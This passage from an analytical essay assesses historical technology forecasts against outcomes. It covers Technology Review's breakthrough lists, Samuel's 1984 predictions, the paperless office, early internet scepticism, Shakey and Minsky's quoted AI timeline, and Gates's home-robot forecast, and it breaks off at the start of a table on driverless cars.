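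Sales are a reasonable measure of economic impact but a poor measure of how people "live and work". A free service can change daily life and earn almost nothing under its own name, and a programming technique may be used in thousands of products without having a market. Funk answered this objection by saying that he would have found any large indirect effect in his searches, but that seems unlikely because he was searching for market reports.

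The results also depend heavily on the search terms. Data mining counted as a success because Funk searched for "big data", but he searched for wireless sensor networks, a 2003 pick, by name and found less than $1 billion. If he had used "Internet of Things", which he describes as depending on cheap wireless modules and sensors, the pick might have counted as a $130 billion success. Instead, he listed the Internet of Things among the technologies the lists missed. Cloud computing is also closely related to grid computing and distributed storage, which were on the lists. If he had substituted both newer terms, six picks would have passed $10 billion instead of four.

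Funk treats robot design inconsistently, calling the term "far too vague" to define products but still placing it among the 14 picks with sales under $100 million. The magazine's claim was fairly clear. Its writer, quoted by Fried, argued that robots in 2001 were where personal computers had been in 1980, about to become common in offices and homes. A scorer could check that claim against sales of household robots, but not against sales of "robot design".

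Funk's test favored the magazine in one respect. He didn't count a technology as missed if it was already growing when the lists appeared, because its success would have been easy to foresee, but he didn't apply the same rule to the picks. Two of the four successes, data mining and biometrics, were already in fairly wide use, as Fried noted in December 2000. Without them, two of the remaining 38 picks, or about 5%, passed $10 billion.

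The eight missed technologies are harder to interpret because Funk found them by looking at what had become large by 2015, which no editor could do in 2003. A fair test of foresight would also include everything that looked equally promising in 2003 and then failed, and would compare the magazine's choices with those of another forecaster limited to ten a year. Funk's rule that a technology must have appeared after 2003 "in the form that eventually succeeded" also depends on hindsight. Smartphones, tablets and electronic books were all on sale before 2003, in forms that did not last.

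Funk also says that none of the eight ever appeared on a later list, and that the only picks related to smartphones were phone viruses in 2005 and ultra-private phones in 2014. This is too strong, because the lists included Facebook's Timeline in 2012, smart watches in 2013, and Apple Pay, which is both financial technology and a use of a smartphone, in 2015. These picks came too late to count as foresight, but they show that the editors did eventually choose consumer products.

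Funk compares the magazine's picks with Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, which had a hit rate of about 45%, but the two sets were scored by different rules. Albright's judges asked whether an innovation had materialised, while Funk asked whether it had sales above $10 billion. Quantum cryptography and personal genomics both existed as products by 2015, so judges like Albright's might have counted them as hits, but both fail Funk's test. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts also had 33 years to come true, while the magazine's picks had 10 to 14. Funk adds that nobody had identified any technologies that Kahn and Wiener missed, but this is weak evidence in their favour because Albright's panel rated a fixed list of a hundred innovations.

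In the discussion section of his paper, Funk mistakenly writes that only one of the 40 picks, or 2.5%, passed $10 billion. His results and conclusion both give four. The figure of one is correct for a threshold of $100 billion, which only data mining passed.

### Five picks in late 2026

Funk's sales figures are more than a decade old, and some of the verdicts have changed. The table lists five picks that people working in AI, chips or neuroscience might now judge differently, and shows sales and use separately.

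| Pick | Funk's result for 2015 | Sales above $10 billion by late 2026? | In wide use by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing (2001) | $1 billion to $5 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Universal translation (2004) | Too vague | No clear separate market | Yes |
| Bayesian machine learning (2004) | Too vague | No clear separate market | In specialised uses |
| Silicon photonics (2005) | $100 million to $1 billion | Depends on what counts | Yes, in data centres |
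| Brain-machine interfaces (2001) | $100 million to $1 billion | No | No |

Natural language processing is the clearest reversal. In December 2000 the best commercial speech recognition could take dictation or obey simple commands, and according to Fried the magazine expected machines that could hold extended conversations in ordinary language. Rotman's five-year horizon, extended by the 30% rule, ended around the middle of 2007, when no such machine was on sale. The pick still failed Funk's test in 2015. People now hold such conversations with chatbots every day, and OpenAI, whose main product is a language model, took in more than $10 billion in 2025. The magazine has since listed several technologies that grew out of the 2001 pick, including the language model GPT-3 in 2021 and AI companions in 2026.

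The 2004 entry on universal translation contains an unusually clear forecast, although universal translation was one of the seven picks that Funk considered too vague. Yuqing Gao of IBM told Technology Review that in ten years "everyone may have this on their handheld or cell phone". Under the 30% rule, any year from 2011 to 2017 counts as correct. Google added a spoken conversation mode to its Android translation app in 2011, at first for English and Spanish, and by 2015 the app could recognise which of two languages someone was speaking. "Everyone" is an exaggeration, and "may" makes the forecast easier to satisfy, but anybody with a smartphone could have the software. It was usually free, which is also why a search for sales finds so little.

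Gao was less accurate about the method. Her program stored the meaning of a sentence as a set of concepts, then expressed those concepts in the other language. Google's app relied at first on statistical patterns in translated texts and, from 2016, on neural networks, which learn from examples without anyone defining the concepts. Her short-term forecast was also less reliable. She expected IBM's system to be ready for deployment by late 2004, while Technology Review reported elsewhere that it could appear in laptops or handheld organisers by the middle of that year.

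Whether the 2004 pick of Bayesian machine learning succeeded depends on whether a scorer treats it as a forecast about machine learning in general or about the Bayesian kind. The entry describes programs that use probability theory to work out relationships from data, so that programmers no longer have to spell out each one. In it, an Intel research director predicted that the techniques would "impact everything we do with computers". Learning from data has since spread through most of computing, including translation and drug discovery, which the entry mentions. But most of this came from neural networks, and the Bayesian models that the magazine profiled have a smaller role.

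Silicon photonics uses light to carry data through components made much like computer chips. Intel began shipping such components in volume in 2016, the year after Funk's figures. Data centres now use them to link servers, and in March 2025 Nvidia announced network switches with the optical parts built in next to the chip. Sales of the photonic chips alone almost certainly don't exceed $10 billion, but sales of the complete modules and switches that contain them could.

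Brain-machine interfaces have progressed but have not reached many people. Regalado (2001), in *TR 10*, described how Miguel Nicolelis recorded signals from about 90 neurons in an owl monkey named Belle as she reached for buttons to earn apple juice. Nicolelis hoped to do for the brain what the pacemaker had done for the heart. In 2012 a paralysed woman used an implant to lift a drink with a robotic arm, and other patients have since used implants to type and to produce speech. But at the end of 2025 their users still numbered in the dozens, nearly all of them in clinical trials, while surgeons fit hundreds of thousands of pacemakers every year.

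Judged by sales alone, the re-scoring adds one clear success to Funk's four, for a total of five out of 40, or 12.5%. A generous count of silicon photonics makes it six. If wide use is enough, universal translation also passes, and the total reaches seven, or 17.5%. These totals are not a new hit rate for the lists, because the other 35 verdicts still date from 2015. The five re-scored technologies are also an unrepresentative sample, since most were chosen because their verdicts looked likely to change. A new hit rate would require checking the others too, including molecular imaging and RNA interference.

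### How long to wait

Funk anticipated the complaint that he had scored the lists too soon. He replied that forecasts become less useful as their horizon grows beyond ten years, because people need them to decide what to fund or study, and most can wait only about 10 or 15 years. He added that a longer horizon won't help if forecasters can't get the near future right.

His own figures partly support the complaint, though. Sales were below $1 billion for three of the nine picks he could score from 2001 and for all eight he could score from 2005. The lists in between do not show a steady decline, and the editors may have chosen better in 2001, but some of the later picks probably needed more time.

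Funk's figures from 2015 were a fair basis for judging the magazine's forecasts, because its editors had spoken of five years in 2000 and of "next year or next decade" in 2004. Natural language processing eventually became very important, but someone who started a company in 2001 expecting the change within five years would probably have run out of money. Gwern, in *Timing Technology*, found the same problem in an old book about MIT's Media Lab. People there had foreseen much of ordinary life in the 1990s and 2000s but were "just a bit off, by a few years", and others made the fortunes. Still, Funk's time limit suits investors better than it does a student choosing a research field or a government paying for basic science. A student who took up language processing in 2001 could have had a very good career.

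Waiting longer can also turn a success into a failure. Facebook's Timeline mattered for only a few years, so scorers in 2013 and 2026 could disagree without either being wrong.

### The magazine looks back

The editors were interested in failed technologies from the start. Techdirt's *Top Ten Emerging Technology Areas* noted at the time that they printed the first list alongside ten technology trends that had never caught on.

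In *On 10 Breakthrough Technologies*, Pontin (2015) admitted that some of the magazine's picks had been wrong, including social TV, chosen in 2010. The editors had seen that social media would matter to television, but they expected the two to merge on the TV screen, and viewers instead posted their comments from smartphones. Pontin wrote that "we prefer to be early than late" and thought picks were more often early than wrong, though he gave no count of either. His example of an early pick was cancer genomics, chosen in 2011, when sequencing one patient's healthy and cancerous tissue cost $30,000. By 2015, sequencing a genome could cost as little as $1,000.

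In the same column, Pontin introduced Project Loon, Google's plan to bring the internet to remote places with high-altitude balloons. Google closed the project in 2021.

That year the magazine also reviewed its first list. One reader, blogging in 3M Health Information Systems' *AI Talk* (2021), concluded that data mining and natural language processing had thrived, but that flexible transistors and brain-machine interfaces had failed, with the interfaces in much the same state as in 2001. That was too harsh on the interfaces, since by 2021 people as well as monkeys had used them to control machines.

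In *techno-optimism and the flop*, Duarte and Zhang (2025) found the 2021 review useful but complained that it drew no lessons for future lists. They wanted the magazine to report regularly on its flops and on how the editors came to choose them. Their examples of flops include phones with 3D interfaces (2010), a material meant to heal open wounds instantly (2007) and cars that communicate with one another (2015). They point out that self-driving cars did progress, but by other means.

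In January 2026 the magazine published an opinion article by Fábio Duarte on why some of its breakthroughs had failed and how to turn such failures around. According to *Flipping Flops*, a notice from MIT's urban studies and planning department, the article grew out of a course Duarte taught with James Scott. Duarte and Zhang give several possible reasons for failure in their 2025 essay. A rival may reach the same goal first, as when Starlink's satellites took over the job intended for Loon's balloons. Some technologies never get out of the laboratory. Duarte and Zhang also ask whether the editors overestimate how well a drug will do after successful early trials, or are swayed by hype, but they do not test either idea against the lists.

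They also propose that the editors name a goal for each pick, such as wider internet access or fewer deaths from malaria. This would make it easier to see why a technology failed and whether something cheaper, such as a mosquito net, might achieve the goal. It would also make lenient scoring easier. Internet access spread after 2015, so an editor judged on that goal could count Loon as a success, although the forecast was about balloons.

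The magazine returned to technologies that have been slow to arrive in its "Impossible" issue of October 2026. It examined six ideas that people had described as "just around the corner" for years or decades, including exercise in a pill and nuclear-powered spaceships, and asked experts what was holding them back (*Media Monitor*, 2026). Scoring all 250 of its own picks would take more work, and the magazine does not appear to have published such a score.

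## Computers, offices and the internet: forecasts checked against what happened

This section checks the claims in individual articles against dated events to show how forecasts fail, since hit rates only measure how often they do. The articles are examples of different types of error, with a few successes for comparison. They are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a hit rate.

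### Arthur Samuel's 1984

In 1964 New Scientist ran about 100 articles describing the world twenty years ahead. Nigel Calder, the magazine's editor, collected them in two Penguin paperbacks called *The World in 1984*. International Socialism's reviewer thought the set "could have been much more interesting" for eight shillings (*The World in 1984*, 1965). Some contributors were far too hopeful, such as the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who forecast that astronauts would be shuttling on regular schedules to a small permanent base on the Moon (quoted on the blog The 60s at 50).

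Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had programmed a computer to learn checkers, published his forecasts about computers in *The Banishment of Paper-Work* on 27 February 1964. AI Magazine reprinted the article in 1983, shortly before the forecasts fell due. In the opening paragraph, Samuel hoped to be less wrong than George Orwell.

Samuel assumed that computers in 1984 would be 100 to 1,000 times as fast as those of 1964, take up a hundredth of the space and cost much less. In a conference talk, *AI, Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, Samuel (1983) judged these figures about right and put the fall in price at a factor of about 1,000.

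He judged his own forecast a little generously. In an April draft of the talk, *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (1983), he placed both the IBM PC and the Cray supercomputer within the predicted range of speeds. But the PC carried out roughly 300,000 instructions a second, not much more than a large IBM machine of 1960. By August he wrote only that computers "now bracket this range". For size, he compared the PC with the IBM 704, which was already about ten years old when he made the forecast. Compared with a large computer of 1964, the PC was about a thousand times cheaper and the Cray was hundreds of times faster, but no machine in 1984 offered both improvements.

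Samuel then described what people would do with these computers.

| Samuel's forecast for 1984 | By 1984 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Small personal computers that double as terminals for large ones | Yes | Yes |
| Computers do all the world's accounting | Mostly in larger organisations | Most of it |
| Highly automated process control | Yes, on a loose reading | Yes |
| Anyone can search large central files from home | A few subscribers | Yes |
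| Any film ever made, on demand | No | Many films |
| Computers read print and handwriting | Print, with special equipment | Yes |
| Telephone calls translated with a slight delay | No | Yes, in major languages |
| Computers learn from experience and converse freely | No | Yes |
| Book libraries survive only as museums | No | No |

Films arrived much later than Samuel forecast. Gizmodo's *This IBM Scientist Predicted Netflix Before The Internet Even Existed* calls him "just a bit optimistic about the timeline". Netflix began streaming in 2007, 43 years after an article with a 20-year horizon, and the latest date allowed under the 30% rule was 1990. Slow connections explain the delay. By a rough calculation, a typical home modem of 1984, at 1,200 bits a second, would have needed about ten months to download a DVD-quality film of about four gigabytes. Samuel's forecast of "any movie that has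 ever been produced" can never come true in full, because most American silent films are lost.

Samuel wrote that people would be able to retrieve whatever part of the central files "the government elects to make available", which is a forecast about withholding information. Gizmodo's writer credits him with foreseeing how closely governments would watch people's use of the internet, but Samuel didn't mention surveillance.

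His forecast about libraries was right about the direction of storage but wrong about readers. He expected most of the world's knowledge to be in machine-readable form. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López later estimated in the journal Science that digital media held under 1% of the world's stored information in 1986 and 94% in 2007. Their estimate measures data, much of it home video, but it supports the direction of his forecast and shows how far off his date was. Libraries also stayed open. By 1983 he was "less sanguine" about their disappearance, because after years with a terminal at home he still found printed books "very comforting". Scientific American's editors had been more cautious in 1966, when they described the goal of an automatic general library as "distant" on the contents page of *Information*.

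Samuel expected telephone translation to exist by 1984 but thought its cost would keep it out of general use. Skype offered a free first version, between English and Spanish, in December 2014.

He judged himself most harshly on learning and conversation, where he had "completely missed the mark". In 1964 he had called them the two basic problems and expected researchers to solve both within twenty years. In 1983 he still thought these were the right two problems. He argued that people would not be able to talk properly with machines until researchers treated conversation as something for the machine to learn, as a child does. He was correct, since today's chatbots learned language from examples, but they took about four more decades to arrive.

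Samuel ended the talk by predicting that people in 2000 would have a pocket computer that doubled as a telephone and a home computer that they left switched on to receive messages. In April he had predicted that home computers would have at least one million bytes of memory by 2004. By August he had raised this to ten million by 2000, which was still too low, as an ordinary home computer in 2000 had at least 64 million.

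### The paperless office

Samuel's title referred to clerical work, but other forecasters expected paper itself to disappear. The idea is older than the personal computer. New Scientist published an article about working in a paperless office in 1957, according to the abstract of its *This Week 50 Years Ago* (2007).

The best-known version appeared in Business Week's "The Office of the Future" on 30 June 1975. Business Insider's *40 Years Ago, This Is What People Thought...* reviews the predictions of the magazine's experts. Vincent Giuliano, a consultant at Arthur D. Little, expected businesses to use less paper for records and correspondence by 1980 and to handle most records electronically by 1990. Others in the industry doubted that offices would change so fast. Several also expected IBM and Xerox to control the pace of change because they had the most money for research and marketing.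 IBM set the standard for personal computers in 1981 but soon lost control of it to Microsoft, Intel and the makers of cheap copies.

George Pake, who ran Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, now gets most of the blame for predicting the paperless office. *Still not paperless after all these years*, in The Conversation, reports that he considered it inevitable. But Pake told Business Week that by 1995 he would call up documents on a screen, and that he didn't know how much "hard copy" he would want. American Heritage's *The Myth of the Paperless Office* also recalls the remark. Pake made a firm forecast only about screens. Giuliano gave the dates, so his forecast is the one to score.

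Giuliano's first date was five years away, so the 30% rule gives him until the end of 1981. Paper use kept rising long after that. Calvert (1987), an official of the business equipment trade association, wrote in *The paperless office* that "we are consuming more paper than ever before". According to Statistics Canada's *Expectations and realities*, Canadians more than doubled their total use of printing and writing paper between 1983 and 2003, and nearly doubled their use per person, to 91.4 kilograms a year, or almost 20,000 pages.

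Computers helped cause the increase. The laser printer, which Pake's own laboratory had developed, let anyone print a clean copy in seconds, and email gave people more to print. Abigail Sellen and Richard Harper, who studied office workers for their book *The Myth of the Paperless Office*, estimated that email raised printing by 40%. They also found that paper was useful in ways that screens of the time were not. They describe a manager at a research laboratory who could find any document within seconds in the stacks that covered his office. The manager hid the stacks in a closet whenever the head of the company visited, and then worked more slowly for a week or two.

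Statistics Canada concluded that the paperless office was "the office that never happened". That was fair given the figures it had, but paper use was about to fall. Conversable Economist (2012) quotes an industry estimate that total paper consumption in North America dropped by 24% between 2006 and 2009. The recession explains some of that drop, but consumption of office paper didn't recover. Statista's *Consumption of printing and writing paper in Canada* gives 1.74 million tonnes for 2010 and 937,000 tonnes for 2021. The 2021 figure is about 25 kilograms per person, roughly half the 1983 level if the two Canadian series measure the same thing.

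The world figures depend on which paper is counted. Production of graphic paper, the kind used for printing and writing, fell to 84 million tonnes in 2023, the lowest since 1987, according to Bizcommunity's *Global wood and paper trade drops 12% as digital media grows*. It rose by only 1% in 2024, while production of all paper returned to its record of 423 million tonnes, according to the United Nations' report on forest products that year. Much of the paper that isn't graphic is packaging, including the boxes online shops use for deliveries. In Europe, production of graphic paper began falling again in 2025, dropping 7.2% (Packaging Gateway's *European paper industry output declines as demand weakens*).

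Giuliano was therefore right that offices would eventually use less paper, but his date of 1980 was about 25 years too early. His second forecast is harder to score because companies in 1990 already kept many of their records on computers but also printed them.

### A wrist computer with a disk drive

The cover of Byte's April 1981 issue, on the theme of future computers, shows a computer worn like a watch. It has a small screen, a tiny typewriter keyboard and a side slot for a floppy disk about the size of a postage stamp. The artist, Robert Tinney, often painted visual jokes for the magazine and may not have meant the design literally. He gave no date, but as a forecast that people would wear computers on their wrists, the picture was correct. From 1984, Seiko sold watches that could store notes, and millions of people bought the Apple Watch after its release in 2015.

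The disk drive is the obvious mistake. Tinney had shrunk every part of a 1981 desktop computer, including this one, which would soon become unnecessary. A floppy disk for the first IBM PC held 160 kilobytes, so the eight gigabytes in the first Apple Watch would have filled about 50,000 of them. The watch didn't need disks to load programs either, because it received them by radio from a phone. The keyboard seemed equally mistaken until 2021, when Apple put a full one on the screen of its larger watches.

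A cover artist has some reason to make this mistake, because readers in 1981 would have taken a plain square of glass on a strap for a watch. Writers have a similar problem. Samuel described fetching online films and books from a "central library" through a "remote terminal". Readers in 1964 could understand those terms, and using them did not affect the accuracy of the forecast.

### Two warnings about the internet

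Clifford Stoll, an astronomer known for tracking down a computer hacker, had used the internet for years when he attacked it in Newsweek in February 1995. He denied that it would change shopping, schools or government. "No online database will replace your daily newspaper," he wrote, and he responded "Uh, sure" to the prediction that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet.

Most of the evidence in Clifford Stoll's 1995 Newsweek essay dismissing the internet was accurate at the time. He searched for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar and found hundreds of files, including a schoolchild's biography and a game that did not work. He said that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the entire internet did in a month. He wrongly treated these faults as permanent, when other people could make money by fixing them. Amazon opened its online bookshop in July 1995,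 and Google, founded in 1998, made the Trafalgar search easy.

For about a decade, believing Stoll would have done shopkeepers little harm. Statistics Canada put online sales at only 0.8% of Canadian retail trade in 2004, and the number of shops was still growing. By 2024 the share in the United States was about 16%. Newspapers fared worse. The Pew Research Center estimates that their weekday circulation in the United States fell from about 58 million in 1995 to about 21 million in 2022, even with digital copies included. Stoll's complaints about harassment, anonymous threats and unedited information have held up much better than his forecasts.

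In 2010, when the article was circulating again, Stoll called it a "howler" in a comment on the website Boing Boing. He said he had been arguing against people who thought the internet would solve everyone's problems. By then he was selling glass bottles over the web from his house.

Robert Metcalfe conceded sooner because he had set a date for his prediction. He had helped invent Ethernet, the usual way of connecting computers within a building, and wrote a column for the trade weekly InfoWorld. In December 1995 he predicted that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". His reasons included overloaded lines, poor security and the difficulty of making money online. He promised to eat the column if he was wrong.

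The only vague word in Metcalfe's forecast was "collapse". He later wrote of a "gigalapse", an outage in which users would lose a billion hours. In August 1996 America Online, which had about six million subscribers, went down for 19 hours. Even if every subscriber had wanted to be online throughout, they would have lost about 114 million hours, or about a ninth of a gigalapse. In April 1997, at a conference on the web, Metcalfe blended his column with some liquid and ate the pulp in front of the audience.

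About two weeks later, on 25 April, a small provider's faulty router misdirected traffic across much of the internet for a few hours. The disruption came just within the four extra months that the 30% rule would allow, but it was far from a catastrophic collapse. Metcalfe was right that growing traffic would strain the network, but he underestimated how much money the growth would attract. By 2001, telephone companies had laid far more fibre-optic cable than they could use.

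### Wired in 1997

Wired's writers made the opposite mistake by expecting too much from trends only a few years old. The March 1997 cover carried the line "kiss your browser goodbye". In the article, "Push!", Kevin Kelly and Gary Wolf wrote that "the Web browser itself is about to croak". They expected people to stop looking for pages and instead receive a stream of news and entertainment chosen for them, on every kind of screen.

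Their main example was PointCast, a free program that displayed headlines and advertisements on idle office computers. News Corporation reportedly offered $450 million for the company that year. Many employers banned PointCast because it slowed office networks, and in 1999 its owners sold the company for about $7 million. Browsers are still in use in 2026. Push returned as phone notifications, which Apple introduced for outside apps in 2009. Chris Anderson, then Wired's editor, acknowledged PointCast's failure in a 2010 cover story that again declared the web dead.

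"The Long Boom", in the July 1997 issue, covered far more than computers. Peter Schwartz, a consultant who wrote scenarios for companies, and Peter Leyden, an editor at Wired, described the years from 1980 to 2020 as a single period of growth driven by technology and open markets. They thought the world economy could eventually double every dozen years, which requires growth of about 6% a year. At market exchange rates it grew by about 3% a year between 1997 and 2019, a rate at which doubling takes about 23 years. They also forecast that people would land on Mars in 2020, which did not happen.

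Schwartz and Leyden added ten things that might spoil the boom, and people now share this list online as a remarkable prediction. Several items do resemble later events:

- a new cold war between the United States and China
- a Russia that turns to crime or to a nationalism that threatens Europe
- a halt to European integration
- terrorism that makes the world pull back in fear
- soaring energy prices
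- an uncontrollable plague

The details match less closely. The plague on the list was to kill at least 200 million people, while most estimates of deaths from Covid-19 are between 7 million and 30 million. Europe's integration stalled in some ways, and Britain left the European Union, but ten countries had joined it in 2004. The list also included a wave of cancer caused by pollution, which has not happened. It left out a financial crash, although the 2008 crisis did more to end the boom than most of the events listed.

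Schwartz and Leyden did not say how likely any item on the list was, so it isn't a set of forecasts in the usual sense. If they get credit both for the boom and for whatever interrupted it, they will be right in almost any future. Their main story was the boom, and it was far too optimistic about growth. The list is still useful, because a reader in 1997 who took it seriously would have been less surprised by the next 25 years than one who read only the cover.

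### Forecasts that proved right

In May 1964, three months after Samuel's article, The Atlantic published Martin Greenberger's *The Computers of Tomorrow*. Greenberger, who taught management at MIT, thought an online computer service might be "as commonplace by 2000 AD as telephone service is today". He expected its uses to include shopping from home and access to automatic libraries.

About four in five American households had a telephone in 1964. In August 2000 about 42% had internet access, and by 2010, the last year the 30% rule allows, about 71% did. It seems fair to count Greenberger's forecast as a hit, because he wrote "may" and many people without a connection at home went online at work or at school, though a strict scorer could call it a narrow miss.

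Greenberger based his forecast on a system that already worked. Researchers at MIT were sharing one large computer through many terminals, and he could see what they did with it and what annoyed them. He compared computing with electricity, then listed where the comparison failed. A lamp needs only a switch, while computers seemed "complex, forbidding, and at a distance from most potential users". He also thought shared machines had delays partly because nobody paid to use them, and he expected charging users to help. In 1967, Popular Science's writer reasoned from the same kind of shared machine and wrongly dismissed the household computer. Greenberger's forecast was about the service, so it came true even though people reached that service from small computers on their desks.

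Pake's forecast of a screen and keyboard on his desk by 1995 also came true, and he had even better evidence. IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* recounts that Xerox had asked him to set up and run its research centre. From 1973 his staff were building and using the Alto, a personal computer with a screen, a keyboard and a network connection. He was forecasting that other offices would have what his building already had, and the twenty years he allowed was about how long the price took to fall.

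A forecast of delay can be just as useful. The Economist's *The office of the future is coming in dribs and drabs* (1978) reported that the integrated office "will be slow to arrive even in America" and slower still in Europe. The individual machines were on sale, but computers could not communicate directly with fax machines, and not all fax machines could communicate with one another. The forecast gave no date, which made it harder to prove wrong, but it did give a reason that readers could check. Fax manufacturers agreed on a common standard in 1980, but offices spent much of the following decade trying to connect computers from different manufacturers.

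### Hardware, dates, costs and habits

Hardware was the easiest part to forecast, and Moore's law was a good guide to what engineers could build. Samuel's figures for 1984 were reasonably accurate. When these forecasters were wrong about components, they tended to underestimate them, as with Tinney's disk and Samuel's ten million bytes.

The trend in computer speed was a poor guide to when people would have a film service at home. The service needed cheap storage, fast connections in millions of homes and the studios' agreement, so it had to wait for whichever came last. Samuel could extend the trend in computer speed, but there was no similar trend for home telephone lines. Similarly, The Economist's office machines were all available years before they worked together.

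Forecasters misjudged both the cost of new technology and the demands it would make on existing systems. Samuel overestimated the cost of translation, which he thought would be too expensive for general use, while Kelly and Wolf overlooked the load PointCast put on office networks. Giuliano assumed that cheap electronic records would replace paper, but cheap printing came first and led offices to use more paper.

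Forecasters had the most trouble predicting how people would use the machines, which fits Wise's finding that Americans predicted the effects of technology less accurately than the technology itself. Scientific American's *Asimov's Predictions from 1964* graded an essay by the science-fiction author Isaac Asimov and found technology "relatively easy to foresee" compared with human nature. Watching early users helped Greenberger, but early users can also mislead forecasters. The researchers at MIT and Xerox were already comfortable with computers and had colleagues nearby to help them. Pake didn't know how much paper he would want, even though he had a whole building of such people to watch.

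## Forecasts about artificial intelligence: too optimistic and too sceptical

Samuel's least accurate forecasts, on learning and conversation, were about artificial intelligence (AI). Magazines have been both too optimistic and too sceptical about AI. In 1970 Life led its readers to expect a machine as intelligent as a person within a few years. In August 2025 The New Yorker asked whether AI would get much better. Fifteen months later, a mathematician and an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis.

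### Life and the robot Shakey

The Stanford Research Institute developed Shakey, a wheeled robot, between 1966 and 1972. According to Nilsson (1984) in *Shakey the Robot*, it had a limited ability to perceive its surroundings and could plan a task, find a route and rearrange simple objects. Life introduced it to the public on 20 November 1970 in Darrach's (1970) article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, which misspelled its name. Darrach described the robot pushing a ramp up to a platform, rolling up the ramp and nudging a block off the platform. He added that a suitably equipped Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from earth.

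People still quote the article for a forecast by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT. According to Darrach, Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would reach genius level within months of starting to educate itself. Many of the other researchers Darrach asked thought the timetable wishful and told him "give us 15 years".

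The eight years from the article ended in November 1978, and the 30% rule extends the deadline to the spring of 1981. No machine built by then came close to what was forecast. With the same allowance, the fifteen-year version ran out in 1990. In late 2026 a chatbot can discuss Shakespeare and tell a joke, but no machine in ordinary use can do those things and also grease a car.

Darrach's forecast about chess was more accurate. He wrote that the program Mac Hack, which could already beat some gifted amateurs, would "probably master the masters" in four or five years. A computer first beat an international master in a serious game in 1978, about a year after the 30% rule's limit, and another beat the world champion in 1997.

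Minsky denied the quotation. Muehlhauser (2016) collected the evidence in a study of past AI forecasts, and much of it supports Minsky. Two histories of AI report that he wrote a rebuttal when the article appeared, so he did not deny it only in later life. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up". Bertram Raphael, one of Shakey's builders, complained that other quotations were imaginary or out of context. He also said that Darrach had never seen the robot perform, because the team was changing computers throughout his visit. The ramp routine was real, and photographs from October 1969 show the robot at work on it, so Darrach may have turned a film or a description into an eyewitness account. Darrach was careless about other facts too. He called Alan Turing "Ronald", and he presented Shakey as a potential moon explorer when, according to one historian, it could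 barely manage a straight corridor.

Minsky also recalled telling the film director Stanley Kubrick in the 1960s that the computers of 2001 would speak clearly but probably not understand very well what they were saying. If he remembered correctly, he can hardly have expected human-level intelligence by 1978. But he was recalling this decades later, and some of what he published at the time was bolder. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". That was also much too early, though a generation is several times longer than three to eight years.

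Muehlhauser asked whether anyone still had a copy of the rebuttal. Without the rebuttal or Darrach's notes, nobody can establish what Minsky said. The forecast is best attributed to Life, which certainly printed it, and should not count as evidence of how well AI researchers forecast.

The project's most useful result was a search method called A*, which was less visible than the robot itself. *Conjoined Twins*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, recounts that Shakey's programmers needed a way to plan its route and published A* in 1968. It soon became a standard way to find routes. The Computer History Museum describes Shakey as "not a practical tool" but credits it with advances in visual analysis and the handling of objects.

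### Bill Gates's robot in every home

Microsoft's chairman wrote *A Robot in Every Home* for the January 2007 issue of Scientific American. Gates (2007) compared robotics with the computer industry of the mid-1970s, when hobbyists had machines but no common software and no clear idea what to do with them. According to the line beneath the headline, he predicted that robotics would be "the next hot field", but he was more guarded in the article. He wrote in the first paragraph that nobody could say when "or even if" the industry would reach critical mass. He could "envision" robots becoming nearly ubiquitous, but he gave no date.

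The dates in the article came from other people. South Korea's information ministry hoped to put a robot in every home by 2013, which did not happen. The Japanese Robot Association predicted that the market for personal robots would be worth more than $50 billion a year by 2025, up from about $5 billion. That forecast probably missed too. According to IDC's *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026), manufacturers shipped 32.7 million cleaning robots in 2025, and these make up nearly all household robots. Sales would have reached $50 billion only if the robots cost more than $1,500 each on average, and most robot vacuums sell for far less. But the forecast looked eighteen years ahead, so under the 30% rule the association has until about 2030.

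About one in seven adults in the United States has a robot vacuum at home. YouGov's *How Americans use and replace their vacuum cleaners* puts ownership at 15%. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) puts it at 13%, counting only vacuums that their owners said had AI features.

Gates was right about the form of these machines. He expected most of them to do one household job and to look nothing like the robots in films. The International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) records that 97% of the 20.1 million consumer robots sold in 2024 were for domestic tasks. One of his illustrations included a robot lawnmower, which is now among the fastest-growing kinds. *We Have Never Been Digital* notes that Edmund Berkeley had already discussed autonomous lawnmowers in *Giant Brains*, a popular book about computers from 1949.

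His forecast about care was much less accurate. He thought it "quite likely" that robots would help elderly people and keep them company, and he pictured one dispensing food and medicine to a bedridden mother. The IFR recorded 536 sales of robots for care at home in 2024, about one for every 37,500 consumer robots sold. It explains that these robots have to work in less orderly surroundings and meet stricter safety requirements.

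A year after the article, Gates said in Scientific American's *CES Special* (2008), "I wouldn't change a thing". He pointed out that he had never promised an overnight change and called cleaning an apartment "really a tough problem". He also had a product to promote, Microsoft Robotics Studio, and much of the article describes it. He hoped this set of programming tools would do for robots what the company's BASIC language had done for small computers. Microsoft closed its robotics group in 2014.

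Humanoid robots are now on sale, but few work alone. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports the IFR's figure of about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025, mostly for specialised jobs and often with a person operating them remotely. A headline on Fortune's *Home robots* page describes a $20,000 humanoid that can unload a dishwasher "but it still needs help". Fortune's *Beyond the CES hype* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that manufacturers have yet to work out how to acquire and protect the data needed to train household robots. The International Business Times quotes a January 2026 letter in which Gates admitted that missed timelines had caused doubt but saw "no upper limit" on how good robots would get.

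### Driverless cars: late or wrong

A race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert encouraged Gates. In 2004 the best entrant broke down after 7.4 miles of a 142-mile course, and a year later five vehicles finished. Google hired several of the engineers, and by 2012 its cars were driving on Californian roads with an employee ready to take over. Magazines then began to predict when driverless cars would arrive.

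| Forecast | Where and when | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
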